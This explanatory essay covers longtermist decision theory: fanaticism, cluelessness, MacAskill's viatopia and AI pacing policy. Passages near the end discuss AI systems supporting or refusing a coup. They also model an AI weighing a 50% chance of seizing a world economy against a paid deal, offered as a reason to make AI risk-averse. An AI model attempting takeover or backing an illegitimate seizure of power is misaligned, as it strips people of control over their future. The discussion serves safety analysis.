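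Bradley Monton defends ignoring small probabilities by arguing that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of independent gambles, but no human life is long enough for long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people's decisions together determine how well the world goes. If ten million people each take an independent one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, but nobody would try if they all ignored odds that small. The reply is less convincing when everyone's success depends on the same unknown fact. For example, if physics rules out minds made of positronium, every donor to research on such minds will fail.

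The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers another defence of ignoring very small probabilities. He argues that nobody can work with perfectly precise probabilities, so a practical rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a very small probability as zero. Wilkinson answers that a rule for ignoring small probabilities must then tolerate small errors too. If we may ignore probabilities below one in a million, we may also ignore those below two in a million, and so on until we may ignore everything.

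### Risk aversion

Risk aversion does not necessarily prevent fanaticism. In a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious person gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For example, she might replace a probability p with p². She then treats a one-in-a-million chance like one in a trillion, but will still give up a sure benefit for it if the prize is more than a trillion times as valuable. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such a person is reckless unless there is also a limit on how much any outcome can count.

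With that limit, caution becomes extreme even at ordinary odds. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life come very close to the limit, and we must choose between two bets on a coin toss. On heads, the first bet gives ten billion extra years of happy life and the second gives 10⁸⁰. On tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. The cautious person must choose the first bet, giving up the far longer life to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

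A limit on value doesn't rule out long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already close to the limit, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. An action that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, could then be the better option, because in that unlikely case the world is further below the limit and helping adds more value.

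Caution about the total value of the world can also favour work on preventing the worst futures over work on preventing extinction. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a future worth 1 and a 40% chance of one worth −1. The expected value of survival is 0.2, which is better than extinction at 0. But if we represent caution by squaring the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, survival is worth −1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28, which is worse than extinction.

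### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) proposes replacing expected value with stochastic dominance, which favours an option only if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of value. On its own, this principle settles very few choices. It doesn't even favour a 99% chance of saving a million people over saving one person for certain, because the certain option has a higher chance of saving at least one.

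But the total value of the world also depends on events we can't affect, such as what happens in other galaxies. If we are uncertain enough about those events, a gamble that doesn't dominate when considered alone can dominate once we include them.

For example, suppose the safe option adds 1 unit of value for certain, and the risky option has a 1% chance of adding 1,000 units. Suppose also that the value of everything else follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much fatter tails. The distribution is centered on 0, with a 50% chance of a value between −100 and 100. The table gives the chance that the total reaches various levels.

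| Total value of at least | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 93.73% | 93.76% |
| 0 | 50.32% | 50.47% |
| 100 | 25.16% | 25.71% |
| 1,000 | 3.18% | 3.64% |
| 10,000 | 0.3183% | 0.3187% |

The risky option gives us a better chance of reaching every level, including those not shown. When the background is so uncertain, one sure unit hardly improves our chance of reaching any particular level, but 1,000 units can make up for a lot of bad luck elsewhere.

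Wilkinson says this works with any background of this shape if its spread (100 in the example) is at least the sure benefit divided by the gamble's probability and the prize is large enough. Tarsney argues that rational people are uncertain enough about the number of inhabited planets to make such gambles dominant down to a probability of at least one in a billion. A government programme with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would then be better than a modest sure benefit, without appealing to expected value. When the probability is so small that neither option dominates, Tarsney's rule permits either, so nobody has to pay the mugger.

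The shape of the uncertainty matters as well as its size. If the background uncertainty followed an ordinary bell curve, the safe option would be slightly more likely to reach or exceed some extremely low levels of value, so the risky option would not dominate. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) objects on different grounds that it is absurd to say neither option is better whenever neither dominates, and recommends dominance only as a backup where expected values fail.

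Wilkinson uses the same mathematics against everyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose the uncertain background is the value of life in the Indus Valley civilisation, which flourished more than 3,000 years ago. Before studying it, we should prefer the risky option, because it dominates. After enough years of excavation, we would know how much value there was, so only the options themselves would matter. If we reject fanaticism, then for some gambles of this kind we would no longer prefer the risky option to the safe one, whatever we had found. We know this before we excavate, yet we still have to prefer the risky option now. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

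However, fanatical views have much the same defect. Someone with a St Petersburg ticket also knows that, whatever she wins, she will want to trade her winnings for another ticket, so this argument alone can't show that avoiding fanaticism is the greater mistake.

Someone who rejects fanaticism may still reach fanatical conclusions if she averages over moral views. If she gives 99% weight to a bounded view on which x happy planets are worth x/(x + 1), and 1% to a linear view on which they are worth x, their combined value is 0.99x/(x + 1) + 0.01x, which grows without limit as x increases. Beckstead and Thomas show that even the slightest weight on a reckless view has this effect. To avoid it, she has to give up averaging, for example by acting only on the most credible view.

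In reply to their paradox, Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, argues that decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that we can reasonably put it aside when it does. People made decisions without it for most of history. But the case for prioritizing the far future usually relies on huge values, so anyone who puts decision theory aside when values are huge needs another reason for that priority.

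### Sums with no defined value

In the Pasadena game, we again toss a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the nth toss, we gain 2ⁿ/n units of value when n is odd and lose that amount when n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

The sum of the terms in this order approaches 0.69. If we add the same terms but take two losses after every gain, the sum becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + ..., which approaches 0.35. We can get any total by choosing the order, so the game has no expected value, even though every outcome is finite.

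Wilkinson argues that our real options may also have undefined expected value. One reason is that somebody might someday play the Pasadena game with real lives at stake, and even a tiny chance of that makes the expected value of the future undefined. Wilkinson does not rely on this argument, because we may be entitled to say we know that nobody will ever play the game.

The more serious argument starts from a time so distant that we can't predict anything specific about it. By then, civilisation may consist of clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe prevents anything in one from affecting another. Each cluster may die out or start new ones. If clusters start new ones at least as often as they die out, and we don't know whether life in them will be good or bad on average, the total value follows a pattern that Wilkinson approximates with what he calls the Aquila game.

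In this game, the chance that the total exceeds a very large size x falls in proportion to 1/√x. Raising the threshold a hundredfold makes passing it only ten times less likely, so ever larger futures contribute ever more to the sum. The good futures contribute an infinite positive amount and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, and we can't subtract one infinity from the other, even if good futures are somewhat more likely than bad ones.

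If we give this model any probability, even one in a billion, the expected value of every option is undefined. We could not say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with exactly the same effects are equally good.

Under current physics, only about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, which would limit the size of the future. But some physicists have speculated that a civilisation could create new universes, so we can avoid the problem only if we are absolutely certain that unlimited growth is impossible. The argument therefore depends on whether a reasonable person can give a strange physical possibility a probability of exactly zero.

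In Wilkinson's repair, invariant value theory, we rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cut off an equal share of the probability at each end, say 1%, and add up the value of the rest, weighted by probability. We repeat this with 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, and the option's value is the number the sums approach. In the symmetrical Aquila game, the good and bad parts cancel each time, so its value is 0.

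In harder cases, we compare two options by subtracting the value of one from the other at each point in the ranking, then adding up the differences. If saving a child adds one unit to every outcome, the difference is one unit at every point, so saving the child is better. A campaign that makes future lives more likely to be good is also better. Reducing the risk of extinction is better if the far future leans towards good outcomes, worse if it leans towards bad ones, and neither if the two are balanced.

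The repair violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because mixing each of two options with the same third option can change which of the two is better. Cutting both ends equally may also seem arbitrary. Wilkinson replies that only equal cuts give every symmetrical prospect the value at its midpoint.

More troublingly, fanaticism returns in an extreme form. If the far future leans towards good outcomes, even the slightest increase in the chance of reaching it is better than saving any finite number of people today. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value implies this. The repair might still fail altogether under more complicated models of the future.

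The alternative is to count extreme outcomes for less than their full value. Wilkinson's example uses square roots, which don't shrink the outcomes of the Aquila game enough to make the sum finite, but fourth roots do. A future 10,000 times as good as another then counts only ten times as much, and the same goes for bad futures. This avoids the undefined sum, but we have no independent reason to choose fourth roots, and there are strong arguments for risk neutrality.

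### When reasonable probabilities reverse the choice

Even if the sum is well defined, we may not know which probabilities to put into it. Tarsney quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that nobody acting rationally would be guided by forecasts more than a few centuries ahead. Tarsney distinguishes two reasons for such pessimism. We might lack the power to change the far future, or we might have that power but be unable to tell which actions would make things better and which worse.

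Suppose a donor can save 250 children by spending $1 million on bednets. The donation may also affect humanity's chance of long-term survival. Healthier, richer countries might cooperate better against global threats, but faster growth could also bring dangerous technology sooner. If the donation changes the chance of survival by one in a trillion, and 10²⁴ future lives are at stake, the expected effect is a trillion lives gained or lost, depending on the direction of the change.

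| Probability that the long-run effect is favourable | Long-run lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|
| 50.1% | 2 billion |
| 50% | 0 |
| 49.9% | −2 billion |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a probability of 50.1% from one of 49.9%, yet that difference changes the donation from enormously good to enormously bad. The 250 children determine whether the donation is good or bad only if the probability is exactly 50%, or lower by less than about one in eight billion.

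Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper "Cluelessness" explains why we can't always assume a 50% chance that an act's unknown long-run effects will be good rather than bad. In some cases the unknown effects are symmetrical, so it seems reasonable to let them cancel. For example, helping a stranger across the road might eventually lead to a tyranny by changing who is born, but so might not helping, and you have no reason to think either more likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

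Complex cluelessness arises when we have specific reasons to expect an action's long-run effects to be better than the alternative's, other specific reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Distributing bednets is an example. If it increases economic growth, that growth could improve global cooperation but also speed up the development of dangerous technology, and we can't assume that these effects are equally strong.

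Andreas Mogensen developed the problem in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021). If the evidence doesn't support one exact probability, we can represent our beliefs by a set of probabilities, here every value from 49.9% to 50.1%. Under a principle called the maximality rule, we may choose an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. The donation has a higher expected value than doing nothing at 50.1% and a lower one at 49.9%, so both are permissible, and they would still be if the donation saved 2,500 children instead of 250.

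Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Once we count all the indirect effects, the rule seems to permit a donor to choose either. Mogensen concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that accounts properly for both the long run and our uncertainty and still supports the usual rankings of good causes.

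To use a set of probabilities, we must still be able to list what might happen. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of essays that we can't, because we have never thought of some of the most important consequences, or can describe them only in the vaguest terms. Someone assessing a new technology in 1900 could not have included its effects on AI or engineered diseases. Suppose the effects we can list make an action worth 10 units, and those we haven't conceived of could add or subtract up to 50. The total could then be anywhere from −40 to 60. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for all consequences may give us no reason to prefer one action to another.

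One reply is that we have to choose anyway, so we should use our best single estimate. A donor who settles on 50.1% after some thought can then compare her options. But her choice depends on the last tenth of a percentage point, and she could easily have settled on 49.9% on another day. Mogensen's rule avoids that false precision but allows almost any choice.

Another reply is that possibilities nobody has conceived of should cancel out, as in simple cluelessness. This is plausible if we know nothing about how an action affects them, but DiGiovanni worries that we usually know a little. For example, an action that speeds up technology will probably bring unforeseen technologies sooner, and we have no evidence that their good and bad effects balance.

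We could also set aside the effects we can't assess and act on the rest. The donor would then buy the bednets because of the 250 children. This gives a sensible answer, but it is hard to justify if all lives matter equally, since the effects she sets aside may be billions of times larger. It also tends to favour present people over future ones, which is the opposite of what longtermists set out to show.

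Greaves has suggested looking for actions whose main purpose is to improve the far future, instead of hoping that bednets happen to improve it. If we think a stockpile of protective equipment is between 60% and 90% likely to have a favourable long-run effect, and any harm would be no larger than the benefit, the stockpile has positive expected value at every probability in that range. The suggestion works only if such actions exist, and research meant to make AI safer might not be one, because it might also help companies build more powerful systems sooner. To judge work against extinction, we must also know whether survival is good in expectation. These doubts don't favour doing nothing, because we are equally clueless about its long-run effects.

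### Testing a calculation

A few checks show whether a calculation depends on any of these problems. One example is a $10 million project that would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a billion. The same money would save 2,500 lives if spent on bednets. The last column shows the project's effect multiplied by the probability and size of each possible future.

| Future if humanity survives | Probability | Future lives | Lives saved in expectation |
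|---|---|---|---|
| Dies out within centuries | 90% | 10¹¹ | 90 |
| Lasts a long time on Earth | 9.9% | 10¹⁴ | 9,900 |
| Settles other stars | 0.1% | 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 |

First, find the outcome that supplies most of the total. Here the 0.1% chance of settling other stars supplies 99% of it.

If we next divide the probability that humanity settles space by ten, the project still saves about 110,000 lives in expectation, more than bednets. It does better than bednets even if we leave out that future altogether, since the other two contribute 9,990 lives. Nearly all of those come from the long future on Earth, so if we also divide its probability by ten, the total falls to 1,080 and bednets do better. The project is therefore the better choice even if we doubt that humanity will settle space, but not if we also doubt that humanity will last long on Earth. Bednets also do better if we leave out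 space settlement and divide the project's effect on survival by ten.

Adding a larger, less likely future also helps test whether the total stabilizes. A one-in-a-million chance of 10²⁴ lives would add a billion lives saved, a thousand times the original total. If each larger future raises the total again, the answer depends mainly on where we stopped listing them.

Finally, it is better to estimate the chances of helping and of doing harm separately. A net effect of one in a billion might consist of a five in a billion chance that the project prevents extinction and a four in a billion chance that it causes it. If the chance of harm is actually six in a billion, the project leads to an expected loss of about a million lives. Dividing the net effect by ten would not reveal this possibility, because the result would still be positive.

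## Choosing actions when the best future is unknown

We can calculate expected values correctly and still not know what kind of future to aim for. If few possible futures are mostly great, reaching one probably requires somebody to aim for it deliberately. But nobody knows what the best futures are like, and people who thought they knew have usually been wrong. In the ideal city of Plato's *Republic*, philosophers rule, poets are censored, and children of the guardian class never learn who their parents are. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, expects our descendants to find any utopia we design today as abhorrent as we find Plato's.

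Suppose the ideal we find most convincing has a 10% chance of being right, and that a future built on the right ideal is worth 1 while a future built on a wrong one is worth almost nothing. If we make our ideal permanent, the expected value of the future is 0.1. If we leave the question open, later generations might have a 60% chance of finding the right ideal and a 70% chance of then acting on it, which gives an expected value of 0.42. Leaving the question open is worse only if the product of those two chances is below 10%, perhaps because a dictator would probably seize power in the meantime.

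### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

A utopian describes an ideal society and tries to build it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this dangerous and recommended piecemeal engineering, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. If a small reform fails, people can see that it failed and undo it. The futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar approach protopianism.

MacAskill likes much about protopianism but doubts that it is enough for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. Many huge problems would arise at once, and people would need a way to rank them. For example, they would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and safer first. Someone who attends only to urgent problems may choose the cures without considering the effect on the long-run future. Piecemeal reform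 also relies on correcting mistakes, which may be impossible after a lock-in.

MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, an intermediate state from which society can find its way to a near-best future. Society can aim for viatopia without knowing which future is best, just as lost hikers can climb to higher ground and look around without knowing which way to go.

A commenter called Simon asked when this advice would differ from a protopian's. The two may differ over settling other stars. The lack of rules for distant star systems harms nobody today, so a protopian might wait until it causes trouble. By then, the first settlers could have an unbeatable lead. A utopian would decide now who should own the stars. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggests banning settlement outside the solar system before 2100. He calls this "lock-out", because it fixes one decision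 to keep a much larger one open.

The three approaches can also work together. The commenter charbel raphael suggests local experiments with different ideals, a budget for solving urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared aim.

### What would count as a viatopia

MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If that future has a value of 1, his illustrative figures for Surviving and Flourishing give present-day society an expected value of 0.08, so reaching viatopia would increase expected value at least sixfold.

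A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify as a viatopia, with an expected value of 0.54. So would one that was certain to get a future worth 0.5, though it could never reach a near-best future. For moral views that don't put numbers on futures, MacAskill suggests a different test, which requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. Neither of these societies would pass that test.

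His provisional list of features starts from John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include:

- material abundance, scientific knowledge and advanced technology
- the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

A viatopia would also need to be able to steer its own future. It would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decision procedures would help people get what they value, and its institutions would be hard to overturn.

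MacAskill and Toby Ord earlier promoted the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the best society would be. This is one possible viatopia. MacAskill no longer thinks the period must be long, because superintelligent AI might let people reflect a great deal in a short time.

Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" is another candidate. In it, many communities pursue their own ideals, people may leave any of them, and no community may impose its ideal on another. In MacAskill's version, the best societies win out because people choose to join them. This works less well for anyone who can't leave, such as a child or a digital being whose owner controls the computer it runs on.

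### Objections to viatopia

David Mathers, another commenter, asked why we should be better at describing viatopia than utopia. The hiking analogy partly answers this, since high ground is useful for reaching many destinations. But some items on MacAskill's list aren't useful for every destination. Abundance and advanced technology would let a society create much more happiness, but also much more suffering. Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing suffering might prefer a poorer society that could never leave Earth.

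The list also favours the values of people who think the most important moral questions are still open. Someone who believes that a revealed religion has already answered them may see little reason to encourage doubt or keep other futures possible. MacAskill can reply that almost everyone would lose more if a rival group made its own answers permanent. This is a good argument for a compromise, but the compromise would not be neutral between values.

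Wei Dai, who also commented on the essay, doubts that we know how to make better arguments win. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and moral opinions are partly a way of competing for status. He thinks AI could make this worse, and that we may need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy before a viatopia could work. If he is right, a society could have free debate and excellent institutions and still become more confident in its mistakes.

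Checking whether a society has reached viatopia is hard because nobody can measure its expected value. We can measure some of the ingredients, such as wealth or the number of wars, but they may conflict. If a new technology makes a society richer and more dangerous, we can't tell from MacAskill's list alone whether it has moved closer to viatopia. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the idea might be vacuous, MacAskill replied that he intended it as a framework for organising thought, though not a trivial one.

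Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a broader criticism by applying an argument of Popper's to longtermists' calculations. Popper attacked the belief that a powerful enough theory can settle questions that the people affected would otherwise have to work out for themselves. Viatopia is less vulnerable to this objection than utopia because it lets later generations choose the destination, but a few researchers could still have too much influence over which conditions come first.

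Simon suggested that well-regulated markets, with taxes on harmful side effects and limits on monopoly, might be the best route to viatopia. Ord replied that even a perfectly efficient market can leave one person with everything and eight billion in misery. Simon agreed that redistribution would have to be part of the plan.

### Keeping options open and shaping what becomes permanent

Some actions delay or prevent irreversible decisions. Others try to improve the decisions that will become permanent.

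| Action | How it works | Intended long-run effect | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing autocracy | Keeps options open | No ruler's values become permanent | A government keeps the emergency powers it took to stop a coup |
| Temporary agreements | Keeps options open | People decide later, when they know more | Some parties cheat while the others wait |
| Slower AI development | Keeps options open | Safety work has time to catch up | Less careful developers catch up too |
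| Space governance | Shapes what gets fixed | The first settlers don't take everything | The strongest country writes the rules |
| Values given to AI | Shapes what gets fixed | AI systems help people reason and refuse to support coups | A few employees' moral mistakes spread everywhere |
| Legal status of digital beings | Shapes what gets fixed | Society avoids both mass slavery and a loss of human control | Rights that seemed safe let one group of copies outvote everyone |
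| Collective decisions | Shapes what gets fixed | Good arguments gain influence over time | A majority uses the procedures to entrench itself |

Some of these decisions could wait for better advice. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider which challenges we can leave to aligned superintelligence. We can't wait for it to handle challenges that arise before it exists, or those where the opportunity to act closes early.

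Rules for space may need early attention. According to Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. A ban on settling other stars would then depend heavily on one country. If that country kept the ban but used the time to take over the solar system's industry, it might be able to dictate the terms of settlement in 2100.

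In Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argues for working on AI character because the values given to AI could affect the long run. A company trains its AI systems to have certain dispositions, and those systems first advise millions of people, then do more of the work in companies, ministries and armies. If a president later attempts a coup, its success might depend on whether the systems were trained to obey whoever gives the orders or to refuse such orders. If the coup fails, later generations can still change their government and values. The dispositions that companies choose may also set a precedent for the character of superintelligence.

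The same methods could make an army of AI systems loyal to the president. Even well-meaning designers could cause harm if their systems misjudge which side is legitimate in a constitutional crisis, since every copy might make the same mistake. If an AI adviser pushes everyone towards its designers' morality, people may also stop developing alternatives. MacAskill favours giving AI broad prosocial drives, such as a drive to encourage users to consider other people, without promoting one moral view.

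He also wants to make AI systems averse to risk. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars and gets nothing if it fails. If it values every dollar equally, it will accept a deal only if we offer at least $500 trillion. Suppose instead that it values x dollars at

1 − e^(−x/s)

where s is $1 billion. A successful takeover is then worth almost exactly 1, so the attempt is worth 0.5, and the AI would prefer any guaranteed payment above about $693 million. This is much more affordable, but the AI has to believe that people will pay, and its attitude to risk has to survive further training and learning.

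### Buying time

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic plans to use the time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

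The delay could affect the long run by giving Anthropic more time to find flaws and protect its systems before the new model exists. That would make it less likely that someone steals the model or that the company loses control of it. If this prevented a takeover, people could still decide what kind of future they wanted.

However, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two to three days from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, and thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its other research, including much of the work that leads to more capable AI.

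Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. Waiting 60 days to use it would lose about 12 days of progress at the old speed, because researchers would still have the previous model. The loss recurs with each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days in total.

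Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures provides that much extra time, though a company that shows it can slow down may make a larger agreement easier. The benefit also depends on how companies use the time. After some earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

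MacAskill argued in the interview, recorded in February 2026, that a much longer pause could backfire because less scrupulous rivals would catch up if the leading companies stopped training new models. Everyone could also keep stockpiling chips, so if anyone broke the pause, AI might advance faster than it would have without one. He preferred to save the slowdown for the period when AI begins to automate AI research. That period now looks much closer. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI.

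Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China for an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long the safety work will take and whether governments can reach an agreement they can verify. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing down slightly instead of stopping. The comparison holds only if the other cars would stop too, or if their drivers endanger only themselves.

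### The costs of waiting, safety and coordination

Bostrom argued that a year's delay in itself reduces the value of the far future very little. The danger is that another catastrophe happens during that year. Suppose war and engineered diseases pose a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and advanced AI would eliminate that risk. Delaying AI by a year then helps the far future only if it cuts the risk of extinction from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

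The delay harms people alive today more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of these deaths, a year's delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the eight billion people alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

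Making humanity safer can also lower the value of the best future we can hope for. For example, a world government could prevent extinction but make civilisation less valuable. If many countries or companies can build dangerous technology, a single power might control the risk better. MacAskill opposes concentrating power this way because any one ruler would probably have the wrong moral view and would face too little criticism to correct it.

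MacAskill suggests that if governments take over the development of superintelligence, a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country. If each of five countries has an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five do is about 0.03%. But the chances may not be independent, since the same AI could make coups easier everywhere. One country might also dominate the coalition, and the coalition would have to hold back rival projects to stay ahead.

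Diversity lets people try different ways of living, but some goals need everyone to contribute. Suppose a million people each care about some common good, but value a dollar spent on it only a ten-thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves. Acting alone, none of them will pay for it. If they all give a dollar, each loses $1 and gets a benefit they value at $100. Yet each would do slightly better if they kept their dollar and the others paid. MacAskill doubts that advanced AI would solve this problem, since people could even alter themselves to stop caring about the common good to avoid contributing. They might need a government that can compel everyone to pay, which would weaken the freedom to leave that protects people in Nozick's meta-utopia.

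### When to distrust the calculation

Expected value reasoning can seem to justify terrible acts. Suppose someone at an AI company values a universe full of blissful AI systems at 1, a future run by humans at 0.1, and extinction at 0. A plan with a 20% chance of creating the AI universe and an 80% chance of causing extinction would have an expected value of 0.2, twice that of the human future. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might take such a risk.

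The objection that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives applies even if the numbers are correct. But a calculation that favours serious harm is also unusually likely to be wrong. Suppose people consider doing serious harm for the greater good in 1,000 cases, and in one of them the harm would do more good than any alternative. If they always recognise that case but misjudge 1% of the others, they will approve about 11 harmful acts, of which only one is justified. Even someone who cares only about consequences therefore has a reason to follow a firm rule against such acts.

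In 2023 a US jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. He had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. Wiblin thinks Bankman-Fried was partly trying to make money to do good. MacAskill, who studied the case at length, doubts that the fraud was a careful consequentialist plan. He says people in the movement are now much more wary of breaking rules and of naive maximising.

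A rule against serious harm can't forbid every act that carries some risk of it, but a rule that ignored risk would let a company endanger everyone without their consent. Amodei defends building dangerous technology by arguing that others would build it anyway, and that a careful company can persuade its rivals to adopt safer practices. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate. The defence therefore needs good evidence that the company reduces total risk, and the company has a financial interest in believing that it does.

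Calculations also deserve suspicion when they favour acting alone against other people's judgement. Suppose ten groups could each release a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that this would be good. The chance that at least one releases it is 65%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If the groups agreed to act only when at least six were in favour, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000. Agreement is less reassuring if they all rely on the same evidence, and waiting for it can block good actions, such as exposing a crime that most colleagues want to hide.

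Finally, an irreversible step needs better evidence than one we can undo. Suppose permanently settling some question has a 60% chance of adding 0.1 to the value of the future and a 40% chance of subtracting 0.1. Acting now adds 0.02 in expectation. If we could wait, learn which effect it would have, and act only if the effect is good, we would add 0.06 in expectation. Waiting is better unless the delay lowers the value of the future by more than 0.04 or we learn nothing from it.

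MacAskill is similarly cautious about his own ideas. He and his colleagues have explored an argument that people in the future might pay for common goods because their choices are evidence about what similar beings elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. The argument makes him more optimistic, but he says he wouldn't put much weight on it even if he could find no flaw in it, because it depends on what future people will believe about cosmology and decision theory.

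When estimates are this fragile, we can look for preparations that would waste little if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Fist and Khan recommend this approach for US policy on automated AI research in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. For example, governments could track how many advanced chips exist and work out how they would verify a slowdown, without yet deciding whether to have one.
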